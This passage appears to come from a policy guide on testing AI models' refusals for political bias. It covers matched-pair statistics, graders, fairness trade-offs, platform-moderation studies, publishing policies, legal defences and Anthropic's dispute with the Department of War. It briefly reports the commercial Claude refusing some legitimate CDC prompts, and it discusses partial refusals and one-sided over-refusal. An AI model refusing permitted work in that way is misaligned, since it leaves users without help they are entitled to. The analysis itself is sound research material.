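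Thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so most testers use a language model to grade them. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of judgments of even-handedness and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. The models grade consistently with one another, but they could be making the same mistakes.

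Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade answers to 250 prompts that Claude had graded, and the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Partial refusals often caused the disagreements. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was polite and neutral but never did the task, while Claude rated the same pair uneven. Claude's grading is right for a test of refusals, and a developer that relied on GPT-5's would have undercounted uneven pairs.

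Graders may also agree less about the products that matter most. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three models as graders, and the correlations between their scores were 0.70 to 0.79 for answers from open-weight models but only 0.44 to 0.62 for answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini. Human ratings agreed well with the graders' scores, but they covered only the open-weight answers, on which the graders already agreed more with each other.

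Abboud and colleagues took more precautions than most. They chose a grader from a different developer than any of the models they tested. They had it read each pair of answers twice, once in each order, because graders can favour whichever answer comes first. They then hid the country names in some pairs and graded them again, which barely changed the scores. In a political test, a developer could replace the names of the candidates and parties with "Candidate A" and "Party B".

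Two people also graded 50 pairs without seeing the model's grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.75 with each other and 0.50 with the main grader. The sample deliberately included difficult pairs, and on the randomly chosen half, agreement rose to 0.81 and 0.69. These grades concerned tone and argument, which are harder to judge than refusals. For refusals, a simple search for typical refusal phrases matched the grader on 96.5% of responses.

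There will usually be only a few dozen discordant pairs, so a developer can have people of different politics read all of them. These readers should also read a random sample of the other pairs without knowing the grader's verdict. Otherwise, nobody will find the partial refusals that the grader wrongly marked as full answers.

### Count the discordant pairs

Suppose a developer runs 400 matched pairs and gets these results, counting partial refusals as refusals:

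| | Refused left-coded prompt | Answered left-coded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused right-coded prompt** | 90 | 22 |
| **Answered right-coded prompt** | 8 | 280 |

The model refused 112 of the 400 right-coded prompts (28%) and 98 of the 400 left-coded ones (24.5%), a gap of 3.5 percentage points. It treated both prompts alike in 370 pairs, so the gap comes entirely from the other 30. In those, it refused only the right-coded prompt 22 times and only the left-coded prompt 8 times, and (22 − 8) / 400 = 3.5%.

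The developer can use the exact McNemar test to judge whether chance could explain the gap. If political direction made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favor either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 in 30 tosses is about 0.016, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The size of the gap is less certain. If *b* and *c* are the two discordant counts and *n* is the number of pairs, the standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*. Here that is √(30 − 196/400) / 400, or about 1.36 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, from about 0.8 to 6.2 points, so the asymmetry could be barely noticeable or nearly twice as large as the test found.

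Suppose the discordant pairs had split 15 to 15. The net gap would be zero and the McNemar test would show no significant difference, but the model would still have treated 30 of the 400 pairs, or 7.5%, unequally. Some of that may be random variation, which the repeated runs and reworded prompts help to estimate. The rest could be two biases that cancel out, for example if the model refuses more right-coded requests under the election rule and more left-coded ones under the rule on hateful content. Refusing to help a progressive with a joke about a church does nothing for a conservative who can't get help with an essay on postal voting. The developer should publish both the net gap and the share of discordant pairs, for each rule and overall.

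#### A total refusal rate hides the difference

Abboud and colleagues reported full refusals in both ways for the pairs about countries in conflict or tension:

| Model | Responses that were full refusals | Pairs with a full refusal on one side only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 3.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 22.2% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The first three models refused about equally often. But among pairs with at least one full refusal, the refusal was one-sided in about a sixth for GPT-OSS-120B and nearly three-fifths for Qwen3.5-122B. GPT-OSS-120B looks fairer partly because it so often refused to analyse either version. A model that refused all 800 prompts in the invented test would have no discordant pairs, so the developer also has to publish the total refusal rate.

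#### Common mistakes in the statistics

A small test can miss a real gap. With 100 pairs and a split of 6 to 2, the net gap would be 4 points, slightly larger than in the example, but the McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.29. If a developer reported "no significant asymmetry" on that basis, the finding would be weak evidence that the policy treats both sides equally.

Testing many rules separately raises the risk of finding bias where there is none. With ten independent tests and the usual significance threshold of 0.05, a perfectly fair model would have about a 40% chance of failing at least one. The developer should choose the main comparison in advance and use a stricter threshold for the others.

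Running the same 400 pairs five times doesn't add new pairs either. If the developer made them by putting different names into 40 templates, the pairs from one template will tend to succeed or fail together. Abboud and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole templates when they calculated their intervals. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accounted for repeated questions and user profiles, the standard errors for the effect of ideology became 8 to 19 times as large. The effect was still statistically significant because it was large, but a gap of 3.5 points might not be.

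The developer also has to label the sides before the test begins. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused to predict Kamala Harris's figures in 2024 but not Donald Trump's. People could argue that this hurt Harris by ignoring her or helped her by withholding bad news. The developer should just record which candidate the refused prompt concerned, because a tester who decides afterwards who benefited can make the result show bias towards either side.

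### Keep a hidden test set

If engineers retrain the model on every pair it fails, its score will improve even if it treats other requests no better. Before the first run, the developer should choose perhaps a third of the pairs at random and hide them from the engineers until the model is ready for release. Once engineers have read and corrected the failures in that set, the developer needs new pairs for the next release. The public Paired Prompts can't serve as a hidden set because any developer can train on them.

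The grader's instructions also need to be tested on examples that weren't used to write them. Abboud and colleagues revised theirs using 20 pairs with human-checked grades, held back another 179 until the wording was final, and then scored those once. Phan and colleagues graded answers with one model during training and a different one in the final evaluation, so their trained model could not score well just by fitting the first grader's biases.

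Phan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding balanced and helpful answers. On Anthropic's test, which uses quite different prompts, the model's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98% and its refusals fell from 4% to zero. Fewer refusals help users who want an argument about tax, but a developer that used this training would also have to check that the model still refused to fake a candidate's resignation. The hidden set should therefore include requests that the model ought to refuse for both sides.

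An outside group with members from different parties could write the hidden pairs and keep them secret. The developer would learn the overall result and the number of discordant pairs under each rule, but would not see the prompts until the group retired them. Engineers would lose some detail about what went wrong, but critics would have less reason to suspect that the company had trained for the test. The group should replace some pairs after each election, when the candidates and the arguments change.

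## Decide what a remaining asymmetry means

A developer may test its model, correct the faults it finds, and still see the model refuse more requests from the right than from the left. Critics may call the gap proof of bias, while the developer may answer that people on the right ask for more prohibited content. Either explanation could be true, and a count of refusals can't show which.

### Unequal treatment and unequal impact

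A model treats the parties unequally if it handles similar requests differently because of their politics, for example by cloning a Democratic governor's voice but not a Republican's. A rule has unequal impact if the model applies it the same way to everyone but blocks more requests from one side, perhaps because that side's supporters ask for cloned voices twice as often. Unequal treatment is always a fault, but whether unequal impact is one depends on whether the rule is worth having.

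Matched pairs detect unequal treatment because the two prompts in each pair differ only in their politics. They don't measure impact, since the tester always sends equal numbers from each side. Counts from real use show impact, but they reflect users' behaviour as well as the model's.

Even in matched pairs, a gap in refusals can have a cause other than party. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested eleven models on requests to argue for or against a position. Refusals to argue against a position outnumbered refusals to argue for one by 2.86 to 1, mostly because of three models, and arguing for or against did not correspond to left or right. If a developer's right-coded prompts happen to ask for arguments against a position more often than its left-coded prompts do, the same reluctance would look like bias against conservatives.

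Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, turned the distinction into two statistical tests. "Independence" requires the same chance of removal for left and right, while "separation" requires this only among items that are alike in whatever could justify removal. They compared January and June 2018 snapshots of 84,068 comments under 258 political YouTube videos. More comments had disappeared under right-leaning videos, so YouTube failed the independence test. Once the researchers matched comments on features such as swearing, misinformation and the video's popularity, the difference was no longer significant.

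That result depends on which features count as a justification. One such feature was the number of dislikes, on the theory that a disliked video attracts more complaints. But if political opponents dislike a video en masse and report the comments under it, controlling for dislikes makes the resulting removals look justified. A developer that runs this kind of test on its refusals should take its justifying features only from the written rule, and choose them before it sees the results.

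### A filter with equal error rates

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests from each of two political sides. On side A, 4% of requests break the rules, and on side B, 2% do. A filter that ignores politics catches 90% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of the other requests.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating requests | 400 | 200 |
| Violations stopped | 360 | 180 |
| Legitimate requests wrongly stopped | 96 | 98 |
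| Total refusals | 456 | 278 |
| Wrongful share of refusals | 21% | 35% |

A person with a legitimate request has the same 1% chance of being refused on either side. Each side can still cite a correct figure to complain, Side A because it gets 64% more refusals and Side B because its refusals are much more likely to be mistakes.

A better filter would not satisfy side A, because the gap in refusals can grow as the filter improves. A perfect filter would stop 400 requests from side A and 200 from side B, a ratio of 2 to 1, compared with 1.64 to 1 now.

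#### Why no threshold equalises everything

Most filters give each request a score and block those above a threshold. Moving the threshold changes how many violations the filter catches and how many legitimate requests it stops, but it can't make every measure equal for both sides. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that prevents it:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

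Here *p* is the base rate, the share of requests that violate the rules. FPR is the share of legitimate requests that the filter wrongly stops, FNR is the share of violations it misses, and PPV is the share of its refusals that are correct. For side A, 0.04/0.96 × 96/360 × 0.9 = 0.01, which is the 1% in the example. Because *p* differs between the two sides, FPR, FNR and PPV can't all be the same for both unless the filter never stops a legitimate request or never catches a violation.

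Suppose the developer wants side B's refusals to be correct as often as side A's, while still catching 90% of violations on both sides. It could then wrongly refuse only 48 of side B's legitimate requests, or 0.49%, so legitimate users on side A would be twice as likely to get a refusal. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) warns of this problem in general terms. To equalize total refusals instead, the developer could cut side A's to 278. Even if all of those were correct, the filter would let through 122 of side A's violations, compared with 20 of side B's.

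This mathematics became well known through a dispute about American courts. In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a recorded reoffence. With base rates that far apart, a tool that passed the maker's test was bound to fail ProPublica's.

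*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. Its three fairness conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and can all nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true. The theorem applies whether software or people assign the scores, so a developer can't avoid this trade-off by replacing the filter with human moderators.

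Equal base rates don't guarantee equal impact either. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a social network in which both political groups contain the same number of toxic users and moderators remove only toxic posts. Readers on both sides benefit, but the mix of posts that remains can favour one side, and stricter moderation widens the difference. A chatbot has no shared feed, so the mechanism doesn't apply directly, but the same number of refusals can still disadvantage one side more than the other.

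### Suspensions on Twitter after the 2020 election

The best-known evidence on real differences in behaviour is a Twitter study that Mohsen Mosleh of Oxford and four colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), they identified 100,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

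The researchers also looked at which news sites these people had linked to in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers had rated 60 sites, of which 20 were mainstream, 20 hyper-partisan and 20 fake news. By those ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites.

Fact-checkers may lean left, so the study repeated the comparison with ratings from 970 ordinary Americans, and the fourfold difference remained. Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, describe a panel of that size in which they averaged the Democrats' ratings with the Republicans' to give the parties equal weight. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* adds that the Trump group still shared far more low-quality links when only Republicans'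 ratings counted. The balanced panel rated the New York Post and the Daily Mail fairly highly, along with The New York Times, and gave its lowest ratings to sites such as Before It's News, so it hadn't simply marked down the conservative press.

The same association appeared in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. In *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025), David Rand, one of the researchers, also describes simulations in which a politically neutral rule against low-quality news still suspended many more Trump supporters.

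The study shows that a gap in suspensions is not, by itself, evidence of bias, but it doesn't show that Twitter was fair. The researchers didn't know why Twitter had suspended any particular account, and they say their analysis can't rule out bias. The nine months they studied included January 2021, when Twitter removed 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the attack on the US Capitol, so some of the gap may reflect a rule that had little to do with the quality of news links. People who post campaign hashtags are also unusual, and the researchers warn against applying the result to ordinary conservatives and liberals, or to other periods.

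A developer can't use the fourfold figure to explain its own refusals, because sharing a link to a poor website is different from asking a model for a cloned voice or a threatening letter. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, analysed how 13 million Twitter users shared posts by members of Congress. Liberals shared posts that a standard classifier rated as more toxic, so a rule against abuse might reverse the asymmetry and affect the left more.

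Developers can also get better evidence than Mosleh and his colleagues had. Nobody could rerun Twitter's suspensions with the parties swapped, but a developer can quickly send its model both versions of a request. If a developer cites the *Nature* study without having tested its own model this way, critics will reasonably ask why.

### When the definition carries the bias

A sceptic can accept all of these figures and still object that people with political views decided what counts as misinformation. Joshua Tucker and Zeve Sanderson of New York University explain in the collection that Jackson edited that if the people who classify content are biased, moderation can look fair simply because it follows their classifications. In the same collection, Spence Purnell of R Street cites a survey in which 90% of misinformation experts leaned left.

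The filter example shows how much depends on the labels. Suppose the true violation rate was 2% on both sides, but graders who disliked side A wrongly labelled another 200 of its requests as violations, and the filter was trained on those labels. It would still refuse 456 of side A's requests and 278 of the other side's. But 276 of side A's refusals, or 61%, would now be wrongful, and the developer's own figures would not change.

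Ratings by Republicans alone largely answer the objection. Community Notes, the system in which users of X write corrections to other people's posts, provides further evidence. A note counts as helpful only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 proposed notes in English from January 2023 to June 2024. Republicans had written 60% of the posts that attracted a proposed note and 70% of the posts whose note was rated helpful, 2.3 times as many as Democrats.

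If partisan note-writers had caused the gap, it should have shrunk once both sides had to agree, but it grew. Republicans didn't outnumber Democrats on the site either. The size of the gap is less certain, because it fell to 1.7 when the researchers used only one of their methods for guessing a user's party. The data also leave out misleading posts that nobody wrote a note about.

These replies concern who applies the definition, but they don't explain why a platform should punish inaccuracy in particular. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* includes a survey of 3,057 Americans about what would make them block or mute someone. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to name false, nasty or racist content, and Republicans were more likely to name "woke" content. A Republican could agree that a post was false and still think the platform had chosen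 to police the faults that bother Democrats most.

The developer of a refusal policy can partly address this by choosing rules that people on both sides want, such as the one against false polling dates. The developer can also adapt the Republican-only check by having reviewers from each side label a sample of real requests, then calculating violation rates separately from each side's labels. If side A's own reviewers find more violations on side A, biased labelling is an unlikely explanation. If the difference in violation rates disappears under their labels, the developer shouldn't use it to excuse the gap in refusals.

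### How users see the models

Many users never see error rates and judge bias from the answers they read. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a 2025 study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and xAI's the second most, despite Elon Musk's promises of neutrality.

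The researchers repeated the exercise with models available in late summer 2025. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok ranked as the most left-leaning and that Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five main models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. Telling the models to be neutral also reduced the slant that people saw.

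The study is strong evidence that the complaint isn't confined to conservatives. It covers default answers to contested questions, so it can't show whether a model refuses one party more often. It also can't show why the answers lean, and the researchers told Fox Business (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*) that they had not tried to judge the companies' motives.

In June 2026 The Washington Post used questions from the study to test six newer models. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results:

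| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers. Arya leaned left more often than right, although Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built the model on conservative principles. A model can evidently lean in a direction its developer didn't want, so a slanted answer is weaker evidence of a political motive. Grok's answers on transgender rights were more suspicious, because they gave only right-leaning arguments, which matched Musk's public position but not Grok's answers on other subjects.

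GPT-5.5 did badly in the Post's analysis but well on Anthropic's paired test. The two results are compatible because in the paired test the user asks for one side's case, while the Post looked at what a model offers when the user takes no side. A developer could therefore fix every discordant pair and still have a model that most people think is partisan.

The Decoder objects that sorting answers into left and right can be too simple, because some right-leaning positions on the Post's topics conflict with scientific consensus. That objection is fair for questions of fact, but it doesn't excuse a one-sided answer on the death penalty, where people can agree about the facts and still disagree about which values matter most.

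### When perception, equal treatment and accuracy conflict

For refusals, equal treatment should take priority over perceived neutrality. In the filter example, a developer could make the totals look fair by adding 178 refusals for side B, bringing its total to 456. But only 20 of side B's violations are still getting through, so at least 158 of the added refusals would go to people with legitimate requests.

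Hall argues that legitimacy comes from how people experience slant, not from a company's definition of it. This works well for questions about values, where the public can read a whole answer and judge it, but less well for refusals, which users can't compare across parties. Still, a widespread belief that a model refuses one side more often is a good reason to test the model again.

Accuracy should take priority over perceived neutrality when the question has a factual answer. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Hall favours neutrality on contested questions but cites this reply as an example of taking neutrality too far.

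Accuracy and equal treatment conflict less often than they seem to. If one volunteer wants to send voters the right polling date and another wants to send the wrong one, the model can help only the first without favouring a party, because the requests differ in accuracy as well as politics. But a developer could abuse this reasoning by blaming every asymmetry on one side making more false claims. It should use this explanation only for rules that rest on accuracy, which in the drafts above means the rule on voting instructions.

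### Choose a remedy

The developer can now work through four possible responses, in this order:

1. **Correct the model** if it treats matched pairs differently by more than chance and rewording explain, or if it wrongly stops a larger share of one side's legitimate requests in real use. The cause affects the repair. When a model rejects one version of an invented scenario as unrealistic, Abboud and colleagues suggest training it to analyse hypothetical cases on their own terms, since it may have no preference between the parties.
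2. **Rewrite the rule** if reviewers with different politics disagree about which of the refused requests break it. Retraining can't fix a word such as "misleading".
3. **Change the ground** if reviewers agree about what the rule prohibits, but the refused requests don't threaten the harm that supposedly justifies it. Suppose a developer bans bulk campaign letters to prevent fraud, and the ban falls mainly on one party. If nearly all the refused letters name their sender honestly, fraud isn't the reason for refusing them. The developer has to find a reason that fits or drop the ban.
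4. **Keep the rule and publish the gap** if none of this applies. A rule against threatening election workers may stop more people from one party in a year when that party has just lost. The explanation should give the refusal totals, the violation rates under each side's labels, and both error rates.

Evidence for the last option takes a lot of work to gather, because someone has to read requests that the model answered to estimate how many violations the filter misses. In the example, 1,000 answered requests from each side would contain about four missed violations on side A and two on side B, far too few to compare. The developer needs a much larger sample, or one that oversamples requests with borderline scores and corrects for the oversampling. If it can't do either, it should publish the gap as unexplained.

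An AI company also has to assign requests to a political side without building files on its users. Reviewers can label the politics of each request and put unclear ones in a third category. Guessing each user's party would give more complete figures, but it would also create a list that a hostile government could demand.

Finally, the developer should decide how large a gap triggers each response before it learns which party the gap hurts. Otherwise it may see a three-point gap as an emergency when the party in power complains and as ordinary noise when the opposition does.

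## Publish, defend and revise the policy

Anyone can claim to have set a threshold in advance, so a developer needs dated public documents to prove that it did. Users can read the same documents to learn why a model refused their requests, but opponents can also quote passages from them and attack their figures.

### What to publish

| Item | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the rule | Users and auditors can apply it themselves | Some users will word requests to get round it |
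| Its ground | A user who gets a refusal can judge the reason | Officials can quote a reason they dislike |
| Examples the model should answer and decline | They settle cases where the wording is unclear | People can copy an approved example as a disguise |
| Audit results, including gaps | Critics can see the size of an asymmetry | The worst figure may become a headline |
| Dated log of changes | Readers can compare each change with events at the time | Readers can also find every concession |

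Keeping a refusal policy secret protects a developer less than it might expect. US agencies can ask for much of the policy material when they buy a model, investigators can demand it, and the FTC's proposed disclosure standard favours openness. Publishing the policy's wording, grounds and examples adds little risk, because anyone determined to find the boundary can do so by trying requests.

Audit results are riskier to publish, because an opponent will quote a three-point gap and leave out the margin of error. The developer should still publish them on fixed dates, since readers will assume the worst if a quarter's results are missing.

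Some details mainly help people evade the rules. A developer can share filter thresholds, the signals it uses to link fake accounts, and the hidden test pairs with outside reviewers instead of publishing them. It should still publish a plain description of what each filter blocks.

#### One full entry

This entry covers part (b) of the deepfake rule. The developer, dates and figures are invented.

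| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | The model declines to create or edit a realistic image, video or voice recording of a real, identifiable person without consent if a reasonable viewer or listener would take it for genuine. A clear notice inside the work exempts it. Campaign videos made with consent carry the same notice. Office, party and opinions make no difference. |
| Ground | Fraud: people would believe they were seeing or hearing something that really happened. |
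| Declines | An unlabelled video of a senator taking a bribe; an unlabelled synthetic recording of a candidate reading her own newsletter |
| Answers | The bribery video with a notice in the picture; a cartoon of the same scene; a candidate's synthetic double, with her recorded consent and a notice |
| Message to the user | "I can't make this look like a real recording without her consent. I can add a notice or draw it as a cartoon." |
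| Audit, April 2027 | In 200 matched pairs, the model refused both requests 92 times, neither 96 times, only the right-coded one 7 times and only the left-coded one 5 times. Net gap: 1 point against right-coded requests (95% interval: 2.4 points the other way to 4.4 points). Discordant pairs: 6%. |
| Known faults | The model stopped 98 of 100 unlabelled fakes of incumbents but 89 of 100 of challengers. It wrongly refused 7% of labelled parodies. |
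| Exceptions for customers | None |

The log records changes to filters and system prompts as well as to the wording:

| Announced | In effect | Change | Reason and evidence | Contact with officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Rule adopted | Reports of voice-cloning fraud | None |
| 12 January 2027 | 1 February 2027 | Notice required on campaign videos made with consent | Viewers mistook three such videos for real events | None |
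| 20 April 2027 | 4 May 2027 | Image filter retrained to recognise notices | Wrongful refusals of parody: 6% in January, 7% in April | A senator's office complained about a refused parody on 2 February |

An opponent would probably quote the figures on incumbents and challengers, which show a real fault. The April change also looks bad because it followed the February complaint from the senator's office. But the first high reading came in January, before the complaint, and readers can check this in the log.

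### Set the conditions for change in advance

A developer can commit itself to changing a rule only under conditions like these:

- New evidence shows that the rule misses a serious harm, or that the harm it guards against seldom happens.
- The model wrongly refuses more than 5% of a sample of legitimate requests under the rule in two quarters running.
- A statute in force or a final court order requires the change. The change then applies only where that law does, and the log names the law.

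A speech, an official letter or a draft bill meets none of these conditions. An official's complaint can prompt the developer to run a test, but only the result can justify a change. If the senator's complaint had led to a test that found 1% of parodies wrongly refused, the developer would have kept the filter and told the senator why. Reviewers can apply the party-swap test to the decision too, by asking whether the developer would have made the same change on the same figures if a senator from the other party had complained.

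The condition on law is the easiest for a hostile government to meet, because it can pass a new law. A developer that obeys it is still yielding to political pressure, but the log shows who forced the change, and users in other countries keep the old rule.

Rigid conditions can also delay a sensible correction. Anthropic published no measurements when it relaxed its ban on campaign material in 2025. Under these conditions, it would have had to wait for measurements even though the old ban plainly blocked legitimate work.

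#### How a developer could abuse the conditions

A developer that wants an excuse to loosen a rule can keep measuring until it gets one. Suppose the true rate of wrongful refusals is 4%, and the developer samples 400 legitimate requests each quarter. The measured rate will exceed 5% by chance about 13% of the time. Over a year, the developer has roughly a 43% chance of at least one such reading. Requiring two in a row before loosening the rule cuts that chance to about 5%.

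The developer could also measure only the rules the government dislikes, pay for a favorable study, or leave the rule alone and quietly adjust the filter. A fixed schedule for measuring every rule prevents this selectivity, and the log should name whoever paid for a study. Emergency changes need to revert after a set period, perhaps 30 days, unless the evidence supports them. The developer could still rewrite the conditions themselves, so it should announce any revision to them several months before relying on it.

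### Outside review

A panel drawn from both main parties could read the hidden test results, inspect the filters and check the log against internal records. Choosing its members is difficult, because the company can pick agreeable moderates from each side, while the parties may send people whose job is to win political fights. One compromise is to have outside groups on each side nominate a long list and let the other side strike a few names.

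The panel's voting rule matters as much. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, allows no party more than three, and needs four votes to act, so it often deadlocks. If a refusal panel had to approve every rule, either side could remove a rule by withholding its votes. A safer design would make the panel advisory, publish how each side's members voted, and require the developer to respond publicly by a set deadline. The developer would find it hard to dismiss a finding of unfairness supported by members from both sides.

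However, advice can come too late. Meta's Oversight Board criticised the company's hasty changes of January 2025 only after Meta had made them. A two-party panel also leaves out people who support neither party, and it makes little sense in countries with many parties. Panel members may also face subpoenas and threats, so the company should remove users' names from test data before sharing it with them.

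### Separate versions for government customers

A developer can sell an agency a different model to meet its needs without loosening the rules for everyone else. Anthropic has supplied the US military with one, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it differs from the commercial product. The usage policy for military work permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Claude Gov's monitoring could record risk scores but not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

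According to the order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial Claude in 2025 rather than a special version. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this. A disease laboratory has good reasons to ask questions that a developer would not want answered for everyone.

Developers should be more cautious about relaxing election and deepfake rules for government agencies, because the governing party runs those agencies. If an agency's version could fake recordings of domestic politicians, the people in power would have a tool that their opponents lacked. A government version should therefore keep the rules that protect citizens from deception by their own officials. The developer should also list every relaxed rule in its public log, using broad categories where secrecy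 laws apply.

A policy should state its exceptions in writing before anyone needs them. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. His memorandum described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations.

### Legal defences

Three Supreme Court decisions from 2024 offer American developers some protection, though none of them concerned a language model.

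#### Editorial choices: *Moody v. NetChoice*

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting the power of large social networks to remove or demote posts. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts under its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to get a better balance of views. A developer can argue that its refusal rules are standards of the same kind.

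The comparison has weak points. The majority did not decide how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether anyone with First Amendment rights makes the choice when a company lets an AI tool decide what is hateful. A detailed behaviour specification helps because it shows that people chose the rule. A refusal caused by a training error is harder to defend as expression, since nobody chose it.

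The defence can also embarrass a developer that claims to be neutral. The developer may truthfully tell a court that it has a right to take sides and has decided not to, but opponents will quote only its claim to that right.

#### Pressure through other companies: *NRA v. Vullo*

After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, urged insurers to cut ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped serving gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if the allegation was true, she had violated the First Amendment, because officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech for them.

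A developer could rely on *Vullo* if an official threatened its cloud provider over the developer's rule on hateful content. The developer would need evidence of a threat, because officials are allowed to criticise a company and try to persuade others to leave it. Even if it proved there was a threat, it might not receive compensation. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

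#### Who can sue: *Murthy v. Missouri*

Two states and five social media users accused Biden administration officials of pushing platforms to remove posts about COVID and elections. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs could not seek an injunction, because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the specific restrictions they complained about or would probably cause more.

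Suppose a model refuses to write a volunteer's parody because the White House called its developer. The volunteer would face the same difficulty, though a public log of officials' requests would give her some of the evidence that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked. The developer could sue more easily, but it has no reason to if it has already decided to give in. If it also keeps the call quiet, the concession may go unchallenged.

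#### Do the defences cover a model's answers?

Courts have barely begun to apply these decisions to model outputs. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used Character.AI's chatbots, wrote that she was not prepared at that stage to treat their output as speech. The parties later agreed to settle. The case was about what a chatbot wrote, and a court might take a different view of a company's deliberate decision to refuse.

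In the Anthropic litigation, FIRE (2026) and other groups argued that the First Amendment protects Claude's safeguards as design choices. The California judge cited *Vullo* in Anthropic's favour, but only to reject the argument that a contract dispute involves no speech. She based her ruling on the company's public statements and did not decide whether the government had discriminated by viewpoint.

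### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, is the main test so far of a developer that kept its restrictions. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every limit on military use of Claude and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in mass surveillance. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

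On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February, and the government acted the next day.

| Measure | Effect | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's directive, 27 February | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products | California court ruled it unlawful retaliation |
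| Hegseth's directive, 27 February | Barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic | California court ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under a procurement statute, section 3252, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | California court set it aside |
| Exclusion under a 2018 supply-chain security law, March | Removed Claude from the department's supply chain | Appeals court in Washington upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

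Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures at issue in her court, so the full set was in effect for less than four weeks.

#### Two courts, two explanations

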